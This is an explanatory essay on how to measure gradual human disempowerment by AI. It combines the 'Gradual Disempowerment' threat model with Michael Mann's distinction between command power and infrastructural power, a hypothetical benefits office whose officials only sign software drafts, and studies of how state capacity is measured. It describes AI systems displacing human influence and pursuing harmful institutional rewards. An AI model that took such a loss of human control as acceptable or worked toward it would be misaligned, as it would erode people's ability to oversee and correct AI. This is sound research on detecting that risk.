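# Measuring gradual human disempowerment when power runs through infrastructure rather than command

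## How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI systems replace people in the work that keeps those institutions going. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) developed the idea as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which AI systems suddenly outmanoeuvre humanity and take control. In the gradual version, no AI system has to plot or give an order. In the terms the sociologist Michael Mann used for states, AI would gain infrastructural power (the ability to carry out decisions across a society through shared systems such as records, taxes and networks) without gaining the power to command. The loss is hard to measure because the positions, votes and signatures through which people exercise influence may all remain after the influence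 is gone.

A hypothetical benefits office shows why a loss of human influence can be hard to measure. Forty officials used to read claims, choose which ones to investigate, phone claimants if something looked odd, and write decisions. Now software selects the claims to investigate, scores each one for likely error or fraud, and drafts the decision letter, which an official reads and signs. All forty officials have kept their jobs and legal authority, so the office's annual figures still show forty staff and a human signature on every decision, as they did ten years ago.

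The override rate, meaning the share of the software's recommendations that officials reject or change, cannot by itself show whether the officials have lost control. If it drops from 12% to 2%, the software may have improved, so that officials rightly agree with it more often, or the officials may have stopped reading. The rate also leaves out every claim that the software never showed to anyone. A more direct test is whether any claimant would get a different result if a machine signed all the drafts. If none would, the officials have only nominal control, but nobody can tell from the office's files what would have happened.

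A single office in this condition is not a catastrophe, because Parliament can change the benefit rules, a minister can scrap the software, and claimants can vote or go to the newspapers. The argument that gradual disempowerment could happen is mostly about why these outside controls might weaken at roughly the same time.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want. They call this "alignment", a word that AI researchers usually apply to individual AI systems, and they do not claim that the fit is complete or that the institutions are just. Part of this alignment comes from explicit control, which people exercise through voting, strikes, boycotts and choosing what to buy. The rest arises because institutions need people, and so have a reason to look after them even when nobody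 deliberately directs them to.

A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and they sometimes refuse orders. Firms depend on ordinary people as customers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Culture depends on people too, though this is a cruder safeguard, because practices that ruin a community tend to vanish along with it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than explicit controls do, and think people underrate it because "we have never seen its absence".

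Competition makes firms and states less dependent on people. A firm that keeps strict human oversight of investment or purchasing will lose ground to a rival that lets AI systems decide faster. Human experts take years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to software. Some of the shift can happen before the software works well, because people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear and firms stop paying for the training. States face similar pressure from other states, especially in defence.

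Once institutions need people less, the explicit controls lose force too. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that can run the plant without the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, productive or content. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites oil-funded "rentier states" as a partial precedent. Where institutions already reward harmful results, such as media that people find hard to stop using, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

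Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence passes between the economy, culture and the state as readily as helpful influence, so people cannot count on the state to rein in the economy or on culture to rein in the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its economic power to win favorable policies and public attitudes. Remedies can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays an income to everyone who has lost their wages. That solves the economic problem for now, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives the state economic leverage over them when it needs them least.

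The argument links a series of mechanisms, supported by historical examples but little direct evidence about AI, and several of its assumptions could be wrong. It requires AI to replace people across nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while firms and states still needed many people for something important, much of the implicit safeguard would survive. The argument also assumes that much of people's protection came from this dependence on them, rather than from constitutions, courts or habits that might outlast it.

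Ownership is a third weak point. People who no longer work might keep steering the economy because they own it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that owning the old assets doesn't guarantee control of the new ones. But the entrepreneurs were human, so the case can't show whether AI systems would take a similar position.

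### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than before, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Both look different in each of the three systems the paper examines.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
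|---|---|---|
| Economy | People keep their wealth and purchasing power but make a shrinking share of economic decisions | People struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich, because AI-run activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art and tradition flourish at the edge of a largely machine-made culture | People neither understand nor benefit from most of the culture around them, and some of it works against them |
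| State | Elections continue and public services may improve, while AI systems draft, interpret and carry out much of the law | The state pursues its own persistence, under laws that citizens cannot follow without AI help |

The paper compares cultural disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states. A measure that counted only artworks and audiences would show success despite this marginalization.

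Most familiar statistics have the same problem. GDP growth, crime rates and the speed of public services could all improve during relative disempowerment, so measures of welfare are close to useless for detecting it. They would worsen only as the loss became absolute, when people might have little power left to respond.

Whether people can regain lost influence is a separate problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment by two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. *H* stands for effective human influence in a given state of affairs, from 0 (none that is meaningful) to 1 (strong), and *Q* falls as the estimated probability of permanent loss rises. Both are shorthand, and nobody has a procedure for computing them, but the distinction is still useful. The benefits office might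 have a low *H* today even though a single ministerial decision could restore its influence, whereas an office whose last experienced official retired years ago might have no quick way to recover.

### What to count

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements for each system. For the economy, they want to track AI's share of GDP alongside labour's, treating AI as a category distinct from both labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how wealth is distributed between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.

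For culture, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring the share of widely consumed content that humans primarily create, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems, and changes in how culture passes between people. It also calls for tests of how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies, since most existing benchmarks focus on technical tasks. For politics, it suggests measuring the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. It also proposes measuring the links between societal systems, such as AI's role in lobbying.

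These items differ widely in kind. Labour's share of GDP is a statistic with a long history, while the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is closer to a research field. Several others measure how much AI is used in an activity, which does not show that people have lost influence over it. For example, a company whose AI systems make 80% of its purchasing decisions under rules that its managers understand and often revise may be under firmer human control than one whose AI systems make 20% under rules that nobody can explain.

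The paper acknowledges this and leaves three research questions open: how to tell beneficial augmentation of human abilities from displacement of human influence, where the tipping points lie, and how to establish that a remedy has worked. These questions were still unanswered in mid-2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adopts the same three as priorities and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI. Definitions of the wider problem also vary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion of losing control to AI as "both diverse and divided".

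Augmentation can also turn into displacement without a visible break. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real-world language model use, describes how this might happen. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams outperform unaided people, and their output systematically departs from the values that people working alone would have expressed, then important work drifts away from human values even though every team still includes a human. An employment survey would count each of those people as augmented. The officials in the benefits office might also describe themselves that way, and they would be right that they work faster.

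### How seriously experts take it

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of expert opinion. It covers 24 AI risks, which 272 experts assessed in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Gradual disempowerment was not listed by name, and the closest category was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and losing control as a result. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including this one, more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic countermeasures.

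For power centralization, a related risk, the average was 18% with no new countermeasures and 11% with them. This risk is that a few people or organisations gain power at the expense of others, so it overlaps only partly with gradual disempowerment. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also lower than the word suggests, since $100 billion in financial losses, more than a million deaths or a global collapse of democracy would each qualify.

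I would not read these figures as forecasts of gradual disempowerment.

 

The survey's estimates cover only five years, which is short for a slow process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. They also warn that specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. One panellist did name gradual disempowerment, and put the chance of catastrophe from lost agency at 10%, or 5% with countermeasures, arguing that cheap controls seldom address such failures. Another expected the problem to be neglected over the next five years, even though that period might hold "all the leverage" for avoiding the worst cases. The survey supports little more than the claim that the risk is worth measuring.

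### Indicators and three tests for them

An indicator is a number or recorded fact that people track because it should change when something they care about changes. Many indicators are proxies for things that nobody can measure directly. Kulveit and colleagues offer the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. This proxy is imperfect, since a long statute can be easier to understand than a short one.

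An indicator also needs a baseline value for comparison. Labour's share of GDP has a century of past values, but an AI share of GDP would have none at first. In the benefits office, a sensible baseline would be how often two officials used to disagree when they assessed the same claim separately. If they disagreed on one claim in ten, and officials now depart from the software's decision on one in fifty, the difference is worth investigating.

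Timing also matters, because leading indicators move before the change they track and lagging indicators move after it. Wages could be badly misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so they look most reassuring when a warning would be most useful. A fall in the number of people training for an occupation might give earlier notice, but it would also produce false alarms, because people abandon occupations for many other reasons. There is a strong case for early signals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small losses of control may escape notice until people have already ceded authority, and suggests following the same measures over time.

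A long list of possible indicators is easy to write, so it helps to put three questions to each candidate.

- **Can anyone observe it?** The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make is a good idea on paper. Somebody would have to settle what counts as a major decision and as making one, and companies would then have to open their records.
- **Can people game it?** Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people are rewarded or punished by it. If a regulator demanded human decisions and counted signatures, it would get signatures.
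- **Does anyone already track it?** A series that began before AI systems arrived supplies its own baseline. One that begins afterwards may record a loss of influence as the normal state of things.

The override rate does better on some of these tests than on others. The office's software could easily log it, but a manager could raise it within a week by asking officials to change a few words in every tenth letter. And unless the office kept the early figures, nobody could tell whether 2% was low.

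## Power by command and power through infrastructure

Sociologists who study states have long dealt with a version of the benefits-office problem, because an organisation can shape many lives while hardly ever giving an order that anyone notices. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) pointed out that people use the phrase "the power of the state" in two senses, and that a state can be strong in one and weak in the other. Much of the later research starts from this distinction.

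### The Red Queen's difficulty

Mann defined despotic power as the range of actions that rulers can take without "routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Civil society here covers everyone who organises outside the state, including firms, churches and social classes. A Chinese emperor, who in principle owned the whole of China and could do as he liked with anyone in it, had almost unlimited power of this kind. "Command power" is a plainer name, but it can mislead because elected governments also give orders, and their tax demands are as binding as an emperor's were. But an elected government has to bargain with legislators, voters and organised interests first.

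Mann distinguishes despotic power from infrastructural power, the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout it. He illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed at once if the victim is nearby, but has trouble reaching people once they are out of her sight. (Lewis Carroll gave the line to the Queen of Hearts.)

Real emperors had the same trouble. Mann estimates that an army in the ancient Near East could march about 60 to 75 miles without outside support. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100 miles, where it stayed until the eighteenth century. To go further or govern what they had conquered, even rulers with unlimited authority had to negotiate with local allies and rule through local notables.

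Modern democracies have the opposite combination. Their leaders cannot openly kill opponents or seize their property, and voters can remove them. But the state taxes incomes before people receive them, keeps records on everyone, and can enforce a decision almost anywhere in its territory within a day. Mann argues that when people in the West complain about the growing power of the state, they can sensibly mean only its infrastructural power, since its despotic power was if anything still declining when he wrote.

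### Four types of state

If each kind of power can be low or high, there are four combinations. Mann calls them ideal types, meaning simplified models that real states only approach.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low command power** | *Feudal*: medieval European kingdoms, which governed mostly through lords, clergy and towns that controlled their own resources | *Bureaucratic*: modern capitalist democracies, where groups outside the state shape decisions and the state can enforce them everywhere |
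| **High command power** | *Imperial*: ancient Egypt, Persia and Rome, which had their own officials but needed other groups' help to reach most of the population | *Authoritarian*: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, where rival groups could neither escape the state's reach nor organise apart from it |

Mann hesitated over the label "bureaucratic" because people use the word as an insult. He kept it because a bureaucracy can organise a great deal but "cannot set its own goals".

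Mann argues from history that the two powers vary independently. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with a huge jump after industrialisation, while despotic power has risen and fallen in every period. Mann estimates that in the twelfth century even the strongest European states absorbed less than 2% of national income. They called out at most 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, sometimes for only 30 days. Those states had little despotic power, and their Western successors still have little even though their reach has grown enormously, so infrastructural power can grow without an increase in despotic power.

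The two kinds of power are not fully independent. Mann expects a state that makes more binding rules to gain power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, even while it stays weak against dominant groups. A large company can negotiate with the tax authority, but a person who has been refused a benefit or citizenship usually cannot negotiate with the official who refused it. A measure of command power therefore has to specify whose ability to negotiate with the state it counts.

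The two powers also affect each other. Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some infrastructural reach for more command, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Infrastructure can also keep a despotic government in place. Slater and Fenner (2011), in *State Power and Staying Power*, argue that authoritarian regimes stabilise their rule partly through the ordinary administrative work of extracting revenue and registering citizens.

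### Techniques that spread beyond their inventors

Mann describes four techniques that have extended the reach of states. A central authority can divide labour among specialised activities and coordinate them, as when an army combines infantry, cavalry and artillery. Literacy lets officials keep written records of legal obligations and send messages that do not change on the way. Coins, weights and measures let strangers trade under a state guarantee of value. Better roads, ships and telegraphs move messages, people and goods faster.

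States have no monopoly on these techniques. Firms divide labour, churches keep records and merchants build ships. Mann concludes that almost no such technique necessarily belongs to the state or to civil society, and that new ones spread from whichever organisation invented them.

Literacy is his main example. In Mesopotamia, writing began inside the state, where scribes in temple storehouses recorded who owned what and who owed what to the community. It remained mainly a bureaucratic skill through the Akkadian and later empires, and it supported despotic rule by making justice and communication more reliable. But writing was useful to others too. By about 1000 BC, when alphabetic script and parchment were becoming common, the leading users were traders, village priests and loose federations of small states, such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks. Their power came to rival that of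 the empires, so over some two thousand years writing ended up weakening despotic rule.

Techniques can also move from private firms to the state. The Soviet state built its systems of communication, surveillance and accounting on methods similar to those that capitalist firms had pioneered in the West. The spread of a technique also does not always reduce the state's power. Zhang and Lee (2020), in *Literacy and State–Society Interactions in Nineteenth-Century France*, argue that literacy in the language of administration made it easier for the state and the population to deal with each other often. Ordinary people who learned to read and write French could make more use of the state, which could also regulate them more.

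Who gains from a technique in the end depends little on who invented or first used it, and more on whether other groups can obtain it and run it themselves. For example, clay tablets and scribal training were slow to copy, but nothing stopped a Phoenician trader from learning an alphabet.

### How need becomes a lever

As argued in the previous section, institutions have looked after people because the institutions needed them. Mann is concerned with the reverse, where people's need for an institution gives those who run it a chance to serve themselves.

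Complex societies need somebody to set and enforce common rules, and the people who do this work become hard to replace. Mann calls the resulting opportunity "a lever for the achievement of private state interests", but adds that whether anyone uses it depends on other conditions.

Serving many groups with different interests helps rulers. A state that keeps order, fights wars, maintains roads and redistributes food can play landowners off against merchants, and both against the army. Mann admits that any ruthless committee chair can do something similar, so state power must also come from something else, which is the state's central organisation covering a whole territory. Landowners, firms and churches wanted the services of such an organisation but were not organised that way themselves. Although they could monitor a state they had set up, they could not do its job without first reorganising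 themselves.

Mann derives two hypotheses from this. Infrastructural power grows where central coordination is useful and only the state can supply it. Despotic power grows where people outside the state cannot control that coordination once they have set it up. They lose control in stages. They willingly hand over resources in return for benefits, and later find that they cannot get those resources back.

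The historical record only partly supports this sequence. It fits conquering empires well, because their armies could force people to work harder on irrigation, mines and construction. This enriched the dominant groups and gave them a reason to keep the army, but it also gave the rulers resources they could use against those groups. The sequence fits early societies less well. Mann cites the anthropologist Pierre Clastres's finding that small-scale societies took great care to stop war leaders from becoming permanent rulers, and concludes that permanent coercive states seldom developed on their own in prehistory.

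Western Europe is the most important exception. From the thirteenth century, property owners turned to states for military protection abroad and complex legal regulation at home. States gained regular taxes, permanent administrations and a monopoly on making law, and several monarchs tried to use these to rule absolutely. In the long run they failed, because the new infrastructure had also strengthened the property owners, who kept control of the state they depended on.

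Dependence is therefore a condition for losing control, not the loss itself. An eighteenth-century English merchant may have depended on the courts more than a medieval merchant did while also having more say in how they worked. An indicator that measured only dependence would have wrongly shown a loss of control.

Mann was unsure whether this history still applied to industrial societies. In agrarian empires, officials sent to distant provinces took the state's resources into private hands, which repeatedly broke up central power. The Soviet Union had more control over its provincial agents than any earlier state, and Mann wondered whether such a state might keep whatever it acquired.

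China since 1980 is a more recent case of a state becoming necessary. State power grew after the government dismantled the communes and grain rations that had tied people to one place, although many observers had expected it to weaken as people began to move around. According to Xiang's *Logistical power*, heavy public investment in transport, communications and logistics after 2000 made the state indispensable to this movement.

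### Power through society

In a later book (1993), Mann described despotic power as power *over* society and infrastructural power as power *through* it. Schroeder explains in the *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power*, a collection of essays on Mann's work, that this distinction matters because infrastructure came to carry influence in both directions. As nineteenth-century states took on more functions and became more closely tied to society, groups outside the state could use its infrastructure to shape what it did.

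A population register, for instance, lets a government find people it wants to tax or conscript. It also lets those people prove that they are old enough to vote or entitled to a pension. Schroeder adds that as the state grew and did more, it became less coherent and less independent in deciding what to do, because its parts served different groups and no single regime controlled every part.

An organisation's reach alone therefore doesn't show whether people have lost influence to it or gained influence through it, even if it handles twice as much of their lives as it did ten years ago. To find out, somebody has to trace whether a change in what people want changes what the organisation does.

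### Testing the distinction on a payslip

Mann mentions tax taken at source as something states before about 1850 could never impose without the consent of the payer, or of neighbours and kin. He does not develop the example, but it is a good test of whether his two powers can vary independently.

Suppose an employee earns £3,000 a month and owes £500 of it in tax. The employer calculates the tax, sends it to the tax office and pays the employee the remaining £2,500. The employee does nothing, and no official comes to collect the tax. Much of the infrastructure for this, including the payroll software, the bank transfers and the clerk who runs them, is outside the state.

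Now suppose the tax rises to £550. In one country this happens after an election campaign, a budget debate and a vote. In another, a ruler issues a decree overnight. The two employees receive identical payslips. The ruler has far more command power than the first country's government, but studying the payroll system would not reveal this, because it works the same way in both countries. If the ruler could still issue decrees but lost the payroll system, they would have to send collectors or strike a deal with local notables, as an ancient emperor did. Each kind of power can change while the other stays fixed, so the two are distinct.

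In this example, moving from an annual tax bill to a monthly deduction also takes a form of resistance away from ordinary people, even if parliament goes on setting the rate as before. Neither concept quite covers this loss. People who pay their own tax bill once a year can refuse together in large numbers, but once employers deduct the tax, employees have nothing to withhold, and a tax strike would need the employers to join in. The government's reach has increased and its formal duty to negotiate is unchanged, but people are in a weaker position if that negotiation ever breaks down.

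This loss would be easy to miss because it would not affect outcomes in a normal year, only when people wanted to refuse. Measuring it in advance would require asking what employees could do if they objected, and how many other people would have to cooperate.

### Three ways to look at the same state

Mann did not measure despotic power because he thought the historical differences were too large to need it. Researchers have done much more to measure infrastructural power, although its conceptual basis is somewhat weak. *State Capacity as Power* (2016) points out that Mann never explicitly defines power. It also distinguishes a state's resources, the policy instruments it uses and the resulting power, which researchers often conflate.

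Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, finds three ideas in Mann's definition and calls them analytical lenses. A researcher can study the capabilities of the central state, the territorial reach of its institutions, or the state's effects on society. For a school system, these might mean the ministry's ability to train and supervise teachers, the share of villages that have a school, and what pupils come to believe about their country.

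Conclusions about a state's power can depend on which relationship a researcher studies. Soifer compares two studies of education in Mexico. Mary Kay Vaughan examined how teachers dealt with local communities, while Matthias vom Hau examined how they dealt with the education ministry. Vom Hau found the state more successful in some of its educational goals than Vaughan did. Soifer regards the two accounts as complementary because each researcher carefully specified which relationship they were studying.

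Soifer also sketches how the three aspects might combine, if anyone could put numbers on them and give them equal weight:

infrastructural power = capabilities × territorial reach × effects on society

Soifer's formula multiplies the three scores, so it can rank states differently from an average. Suppose one state scores 0.9 for capabilities, 0.2 for reach and 0.5 for effects, while another scores 0.5 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.53 against 0.50, but the lower power under the formula, 0.09 against 0.125, because strong capabilities in the capital do not make up for a lack of reach elsewhere. A state that scores zero on any aspect has no infrastructural power, whatever its other scores. Soifer notes that the formula awkwardly combines capabilities and reach, which must exist before a state can act, with effects, which researchers can only assess afterwards.

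He identifies several common mistakes in measurement, such as treating resources as capabilities. Money and staff may be reasonable evidence of what a state can do, but only if the researcher first decides which capability matters and then picks the resource most relevant to it.

Another mistake is to choose a number that fits none of the lenses. Soifer's example is James Fearon and David Laitin's work on civil war, which used GDP per capita as a stand-in for state strength. Other researchers had taken the same number as evidence that poor people have less to lose by joining a rebellion. A correlation between low income and civil war is compatible with both theories, so it cannot show that weak states were the cause.

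Soifer also objects to the assumption that a state strong in one area is strong in all of them. A government that collects taxes efficiently may have little control over its police. Researchers who combine policing, schooling and taxation into one score miss such cases and may have no term for them.

### One estimate from 21 indicators

In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) combine 21 indicators to estimate state capacity as a single quantity, which nobody can observe directly. They have good reason to do so, since every available indicator has gaps or errors and few cover many countries for long. Their data run from 1960 to 2015 and cover up to 163 countries in a given year.

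They leave out Mann's despotic power because they want to separate what a state can do from how it decides what to do. They also avoid judging states by results such as school enrolment or infant mortality, since a government may be able to improve these and choose not to. Their indicators relate to three abilities: raising revenue, using force and administering policy.

Total tax revenue is a noisy measure of a state's administrative capacity, because a capable state may prefer low taxes. The mix of taxes is more informative. Customs officers can collect a tax on imports at a few ports, while an income tax requires records on large numbers of people and firms. So if two countries both collect 20% of GDP in tax, the one that gets more of it from income taxes probably has the stronger administration.

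The statistical model treats each indicator as an imperfect signal of hidden capacity. In its simplest form,

*x* = *c* + *λy* + *ε*

where *x* is the value of one indicator for one country in one year, *y* is the country's capacity in that year, *λ* is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, *c* is a constant and *ε* is error. The model estimates all the *λ*s and *y*s together. If a country has no usable tax figures for 1974, its other indicators can still supply an estimate, with more uncertainty attached. The typical country-year has 12 indicators out of the 21.

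Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate two or three separate kinds of capacity, but these models failed to converge, meaning that repeated runs did not settle on a consistent answer. They conclude that the three abilities support one another so closely that they are hard to separate in the data. This is plausible, since armies need taxes and tax collectors need some force behind them. Soifer's objection still applies, however, because a pattern that holds across thousands of country-years can coexist with individual states that are strong in one area and weak in another, and a single score would describe those states badly.

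Some of the results illustrate the difference between resources and power. The number of police officers per person has almost no correlation with estimated capacity (0.03), and the figure for military personnel is 0.26, while the World Bank's rating of how well a country produces statistics has a correlation of 0.83. The police result is more striking because all of these indicators went into the estimate, which builds in some correlation. Hanson and Sigman suggest that rulers hire more security forces because they are weak or embattled, and that training and organisation matter more than numbers.

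Hanson and Sigman checked the estimate against a more concrete measure, an experiment in which Alberto Chong and colleagues mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal services to return them. About 60% came back, after 228 days on average. Among countries with similar GDP per capita, a capacity score one point higher (roughly one standard deviation) was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned and a wait about 69 days shorter.

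The estimate has limits. It correlates strongly with GDP per capita, at 0.79, and several of its inputs are expert ratings, which may partly reflect how rich or orderly a country seems to the expert. It also gives each country only one number per year. Soifer cites research finding that the Peruvian state has never exercised effective control over the Amazon, but a national score averages the Amazon with Lima. Hanson and Sigman see research on differences within countries as a complement to their own.

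Some researchers have therefore counted the state's presence place by place. *State capacity*, an essay on the Broadstreet blog, describes studies that count local officials in Mexican municipalities after the revolution, Indian districts under colonial rule and Southern US counties in 1880. Soifer proposes a scheme for contemporary Latin America that covers security, taxation and administration, and is meant to capture how the state's reach varies across territory and social groups. Such counts take more work than a national score. They still measure staff, so they share the problems of police numbers, but they can show where the state is absent.

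### What rounded ages reveal

Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, used a cleverer proxy from ordinary census data, whether people know their own age, to measure what they call state presence: how often people deal with the state's officials, rules and institutions, and take them into account when making decisions.

In a society with little government, people have few uses for an exact age. A modern state gives them reasons to know their age, because it determines when they can vote, marry, work or draw a pension. The state also gives them birth certificates and identity cards that record it, and schools where they learn the arithmetic to work it out. People who lack these things tend to estimate their age, often as a round number. One Moroccan woman told a census official that her generation had no recorded dates of birth, and that she was 60 but had not reached 70.

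In an accurate census, the number of people changes gradually from one age to the next. Where many people guess their ages, the counts spike at 30, 35, 40 and so on. Demographers measure these spikes with the Myers index, which compares how often reported ages end in each digit from 0 to 9. If people report their ages accurately, each digit should account for about 10% of the population.

In a simplified example, 200 out of 1,000 people give an age ending in 0, 160 give one ending in 5, and 80 give each of the other eight digits. The deviations from 10% are 10 points for 0, 6 points for 5 and 2 points for each of the others, which makes 32 in total. Halving this avoids counting each misplaced person twice, once at a digit with too many people and once at a digit with too few. The index is 16, so at least 16% of these people would have to change their answers to make all ten digits equally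 common.

The full index needs one more step because deaths reduce the number of people at older ages. In the group aged 20 to 79, slightly more people are 20 than 29, which would make the final digit 0 look too common even in a perfect census. Myers's method repeats the count ten times, starting at 20, then at 21, and so on up to 29, and adds the results so that each digit comes first once.

Switzerland's 2000 census scores 0.154 on this index and France's 2006 census scores 0.315, even though the post-war baby boom gave France a much more uneven age distribution. Sierra Leone's 2004 census scores 22.071, which means that at least 22% of Sierra Leoneans appear in it with the wrong age.

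A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because opposite errors can nearly cancel out. Lee and Zhang construct an imaginary population in which about 70% of people in their twenties report an odd age, while about 72% of people in their thirties report an even one. Without the blending step, the index would be about 20 for the twenties alone and 22 for the thirties alone. For both groups together it falls to about 4, which looks respectable even though age reporting is poor in both.

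The index could be measuring poverty and poor schooling rather than the state. To account for income, Lee and Zhang assembled 250 censuses from 84 countries and removed the part of the score that GDP per capita could predict. The remainder still correlated strongly with the share of births that parents register with the state (−0.67 across 49 countries), and about as strongly with literacy. Rwanda in 1991 and China in 1982 had far more state presence than their incomes would suggest. Rwanda's genocide took place three years after that census, so a strong presence is no evidence that a state treats its people well.

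The index seems to measure something different from administrative competence. Lee and Zhang also compared it with data on returned letters from Chong's project and found essentially no relationship after adjusting for income, whereas Hanson and Sigman's estimate did predict the return of letters after a similar adjustment. Both are meant to capture state strength, but the index seems closer to how much contact people have with the state, and Hanson and Sigman's estimate to how well the state does its work. Lee and Zhang illustrate the difference with Italy, where people who bribe inspectors or hide income break the state's rules but have to organise much of their lives around those rules to do so.

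Information about people also gives power over them only if someone is in a position to use it. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) combines statistics from many countries with histories of Argentina and Chile, and finds that states with accurate information about their people and economies are better at raising revenue. But *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that France began under Napoleon, argues that when politics is unstable, the benefits may not extend beyond the local level.

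### When the state supplies the evidence

Most of the data in these studies come from states themselves, which run the censuses, publish the budgets and count the police. Lee and Zhang's sample excludes states too weak to hold a census, so it lacks data where state presence is likely to be lowest.

Careless census officials can also distort the Myers index. Skipping a house has little effect, since the missing people are as likely to be 21 as 22. But an official who invents answers may well pick round numbers, which makes the population look ignorant of its own age. In hilly parts of Nepal in 1961, some officials sat on high ground and asked a local person who lived in the houses they could see below. Lee and Zhang test for invented answers indirectly, by comparing the index with expert ratings of how professionally a country recruits and disciplines its officials. They find no significant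 correlation and conclude that invented answers are not the main source of the pattern. This is reassuring but not decisive, because a well-run civil service can still employ careless temporary staff for a census.

*Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes what the state's machinery is able to collect from the distortion that enters as officials pass the results along. A single accuracy score would combine the two. The same bad figure could come from a village that nobody visited or from an office that altered a good count, and these problems would need different remedies.

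Even with perfect data, researchers can disagree about what a proxy measures. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari re-examine the rounded ages in Italy's 1871 census. They note that economic historians usually read these as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists and social historians explain them more by the state or by culture.

Demographers can detect rounded ages without trusting the government or visiting households, because they know that accurate ages would form a roughly smooth curve. Most official figures can't be checked this way. If a ministry reports that its staff carried out 4,000 inspections last year, the only way to check the number is to find out what the inspectors did.

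## Whether the distinction applies to AI systems

Mann wrote about states, which have officials, borders and armies. Applying his distinction to AI takes an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming shared infrastructure.
2. People come to need these systems.
3. Their need gives somebody, or something, a lever over outcomes.
4. The lever can move outcomes away from what people want without anyone giving a command.

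Published work offers some support for each premise, though the fourth is much weaker than the others. Combining them into one argument is an inference, because very little research applies Mann's distinction to losing control to AI.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of particular AI systems, and the number of users does not show which ones. A spelling checker with a hundred million users is hardly infrastructure if they could all manage without it tomorrow. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) draws three conditions from older studies of infrastructure: other people organise their work around the technology, they need access to it to take part in something, and they could not replace it without serious disruption. The software in the benefits office meets all three if officials have rearranged their day around its drafts,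 claimants can get money only through it, and returning to the old way of working would hold up payments for months. Many AI products meet none of these conditions.

Being infrastructure is also different from having infrastructural power. A payroll system is infrastructure, but the tax office carries out decisions through it. The first premise establishes only that there is infrastructure through which power can be exercised.

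The mechanism behind the second premise is fairly ordinary. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how organisations redesign procedures around a system's outputs, train staff to work with it, and add other technology that depends on it. When the system ages, they build its successor on the same design because starting again would be harder.

A more speculative version concerns governments after AI can do most human intellectual work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that human deliberation will look slow and expensive beside automated decisions, so institutions will cut it. People who no longer deliberate lose the skill, and eventually cannot contest what the systems do, although they keep their votes and formal authority. The last link, from lost skill to a permanent loss of control,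 looks weakest, because people can relearn a skill if somebody has kept the records and will pay for the training.

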